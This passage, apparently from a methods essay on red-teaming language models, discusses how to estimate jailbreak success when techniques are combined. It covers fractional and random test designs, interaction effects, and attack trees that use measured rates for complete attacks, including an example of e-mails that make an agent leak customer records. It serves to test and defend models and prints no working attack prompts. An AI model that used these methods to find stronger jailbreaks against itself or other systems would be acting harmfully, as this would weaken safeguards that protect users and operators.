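If one case has no successes, the ordinary estimate becomes infinite. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) had this problem with a Claude model that never complied when the image was noise, and it treats the large estimated effect only as a description. The study also tried to separate three image properties, but each had a single value within each type of image, so the regression could hardly distinguish them. A tester who always encodes requests that include a role would have the same difficulty separating the effect of the role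 from that of the encoding.

### Testing a fraction of the combinations

FAR.AI's 67 techniques can form 2,211 pairs, or 4,422 if order matters, and 47,905 groups of three. Testing each unordered pair on 100 requests would take 221,100 responses from one model, and doing the same for each group of three would take almost 4.8 million. FAR.AI's rules for combining techniques allow at most 1,807 pairs.

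A tester can save money by running only some combinations, but the choice of combinations affects what the results mean. Suppose a third technique also works 10% of the time alone, and all three together work 5% of the time. One standard design tests four of the eight possible combinations: each technique alone and all three together. The average success rate is 7.5% in the two tests with the role and 10% in the two without it, so the role seems to lower success by 2.5 percentage points. On its own, however, the role raises the rate from 2% to 10%. The design can't separate the effect of the role from the interaction between the other two techniques.

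Choosing combinations at random reduces this problem but tests some pairs only a few times. In FAR.AI's sample of 1,000 random attacks, each core strategy appeared about 43 times. If the 17 transformations and the option of using none were equally common, a given strategy and transformation would have appeared together only two or three times. Two augmentations would have appeared together about 250 times if each was in half the attacks.

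A regression with every possible pair would also have more than 1,800 coefficients. Results from 1,000 different combinations can't determine them all, however many requests the tester tries with each. Analysts usually assume that most interactions are close to zero and let the software shrink the weak ones.

That assumption is doubtful for jailbreaks. If the role and the encoding together had worked 10% of the time, the same as either alone, the logistic interaction would still be strongly negative, because multiplying the odds gives a prediction of 38%. Bugnot and colleagues found that few pairs of techniques worked better than the stronger technique alone, so negative interactions on this scale may be normal. A tester should therefore leave some combinations out when fitting the regression, then check whether it predicts them correctly.

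A defender can also test in rounds, starting with a broad sample and then concentrating on the combinations that look most promising. This suits a defender who wants to find the strongest attack, but it can miss two techniques that are weak alone and strong together. The fitted model also describes only the techniques, target models and requests in the test. It needs a separate term for each order of the same two techniques, and it doesn't cover an attacker who changes the next prompt after each reply.

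### Combining a tree with tests of complete attacks

Analysts can keep a tree for the access and infrastructure parts of an attack, where they can often check each step, and use measured results for everything between the prompt and the answer.

The example tree would keep the OR gate at its root and the leaves for downloading or stealing a model's weights. One leaf would replace the four nodes for passing the input filter, getting the model to comply, passing the output filter and getting a correct answer. Its value would be how often complete attacks on the whole system produce a correct answer. The analyst would need separate values for attackers with different access and different numbers of attempts. Regression could help choose which combinations to test next, but the leaf's values would still need to come from measurements.

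The tree's AND gates can still multiply probabilities if testers measure each later step only on attacks that passed the earlier ones. Suppose 30% of malicious e-mails get through a filter and reach an agent, and 5% of those make it reveal a customer's records. The overall rate is 0.3 × 0.05 = 1.5%, whether or not the steps are independent. The result could be wrong if testers had measured the 5% on e-mails they gave the agent directly, because the e-mails that get through the filter may be unusually weak or strong.

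The tree still shows which attacks become impossible if the defender withdraws a fine-tuning service. But if the defender changes an output filter, testers have to measure the combined leaf again.

Nobody appears to have published a full example of this for jailbreaks, but the main parts exist. *ATAG* (2025) generates attack graphs for multi-agent AI applications from a description of the agents, their tools and the connections between them. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) describes software that draws combined attack and fault trees for a drone from its current components and data flow, and can update them while the system runs. The researchers acknowledge that such trees can't represent the system's state directly. For the language-model part, Alotaibi and Ahmed have shown how to test an assembled stack.

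Van hamme and colleagues' analysis of the booking agent would be a good place to try the combination. It already includes a tree of the ways data can leave the system, but it uses an expert rating for how easily a customer can manipulate the model. Testers could replace that rating with results from complete e-mail attacks on the running agent, and repeat the tests after each change to its defences.
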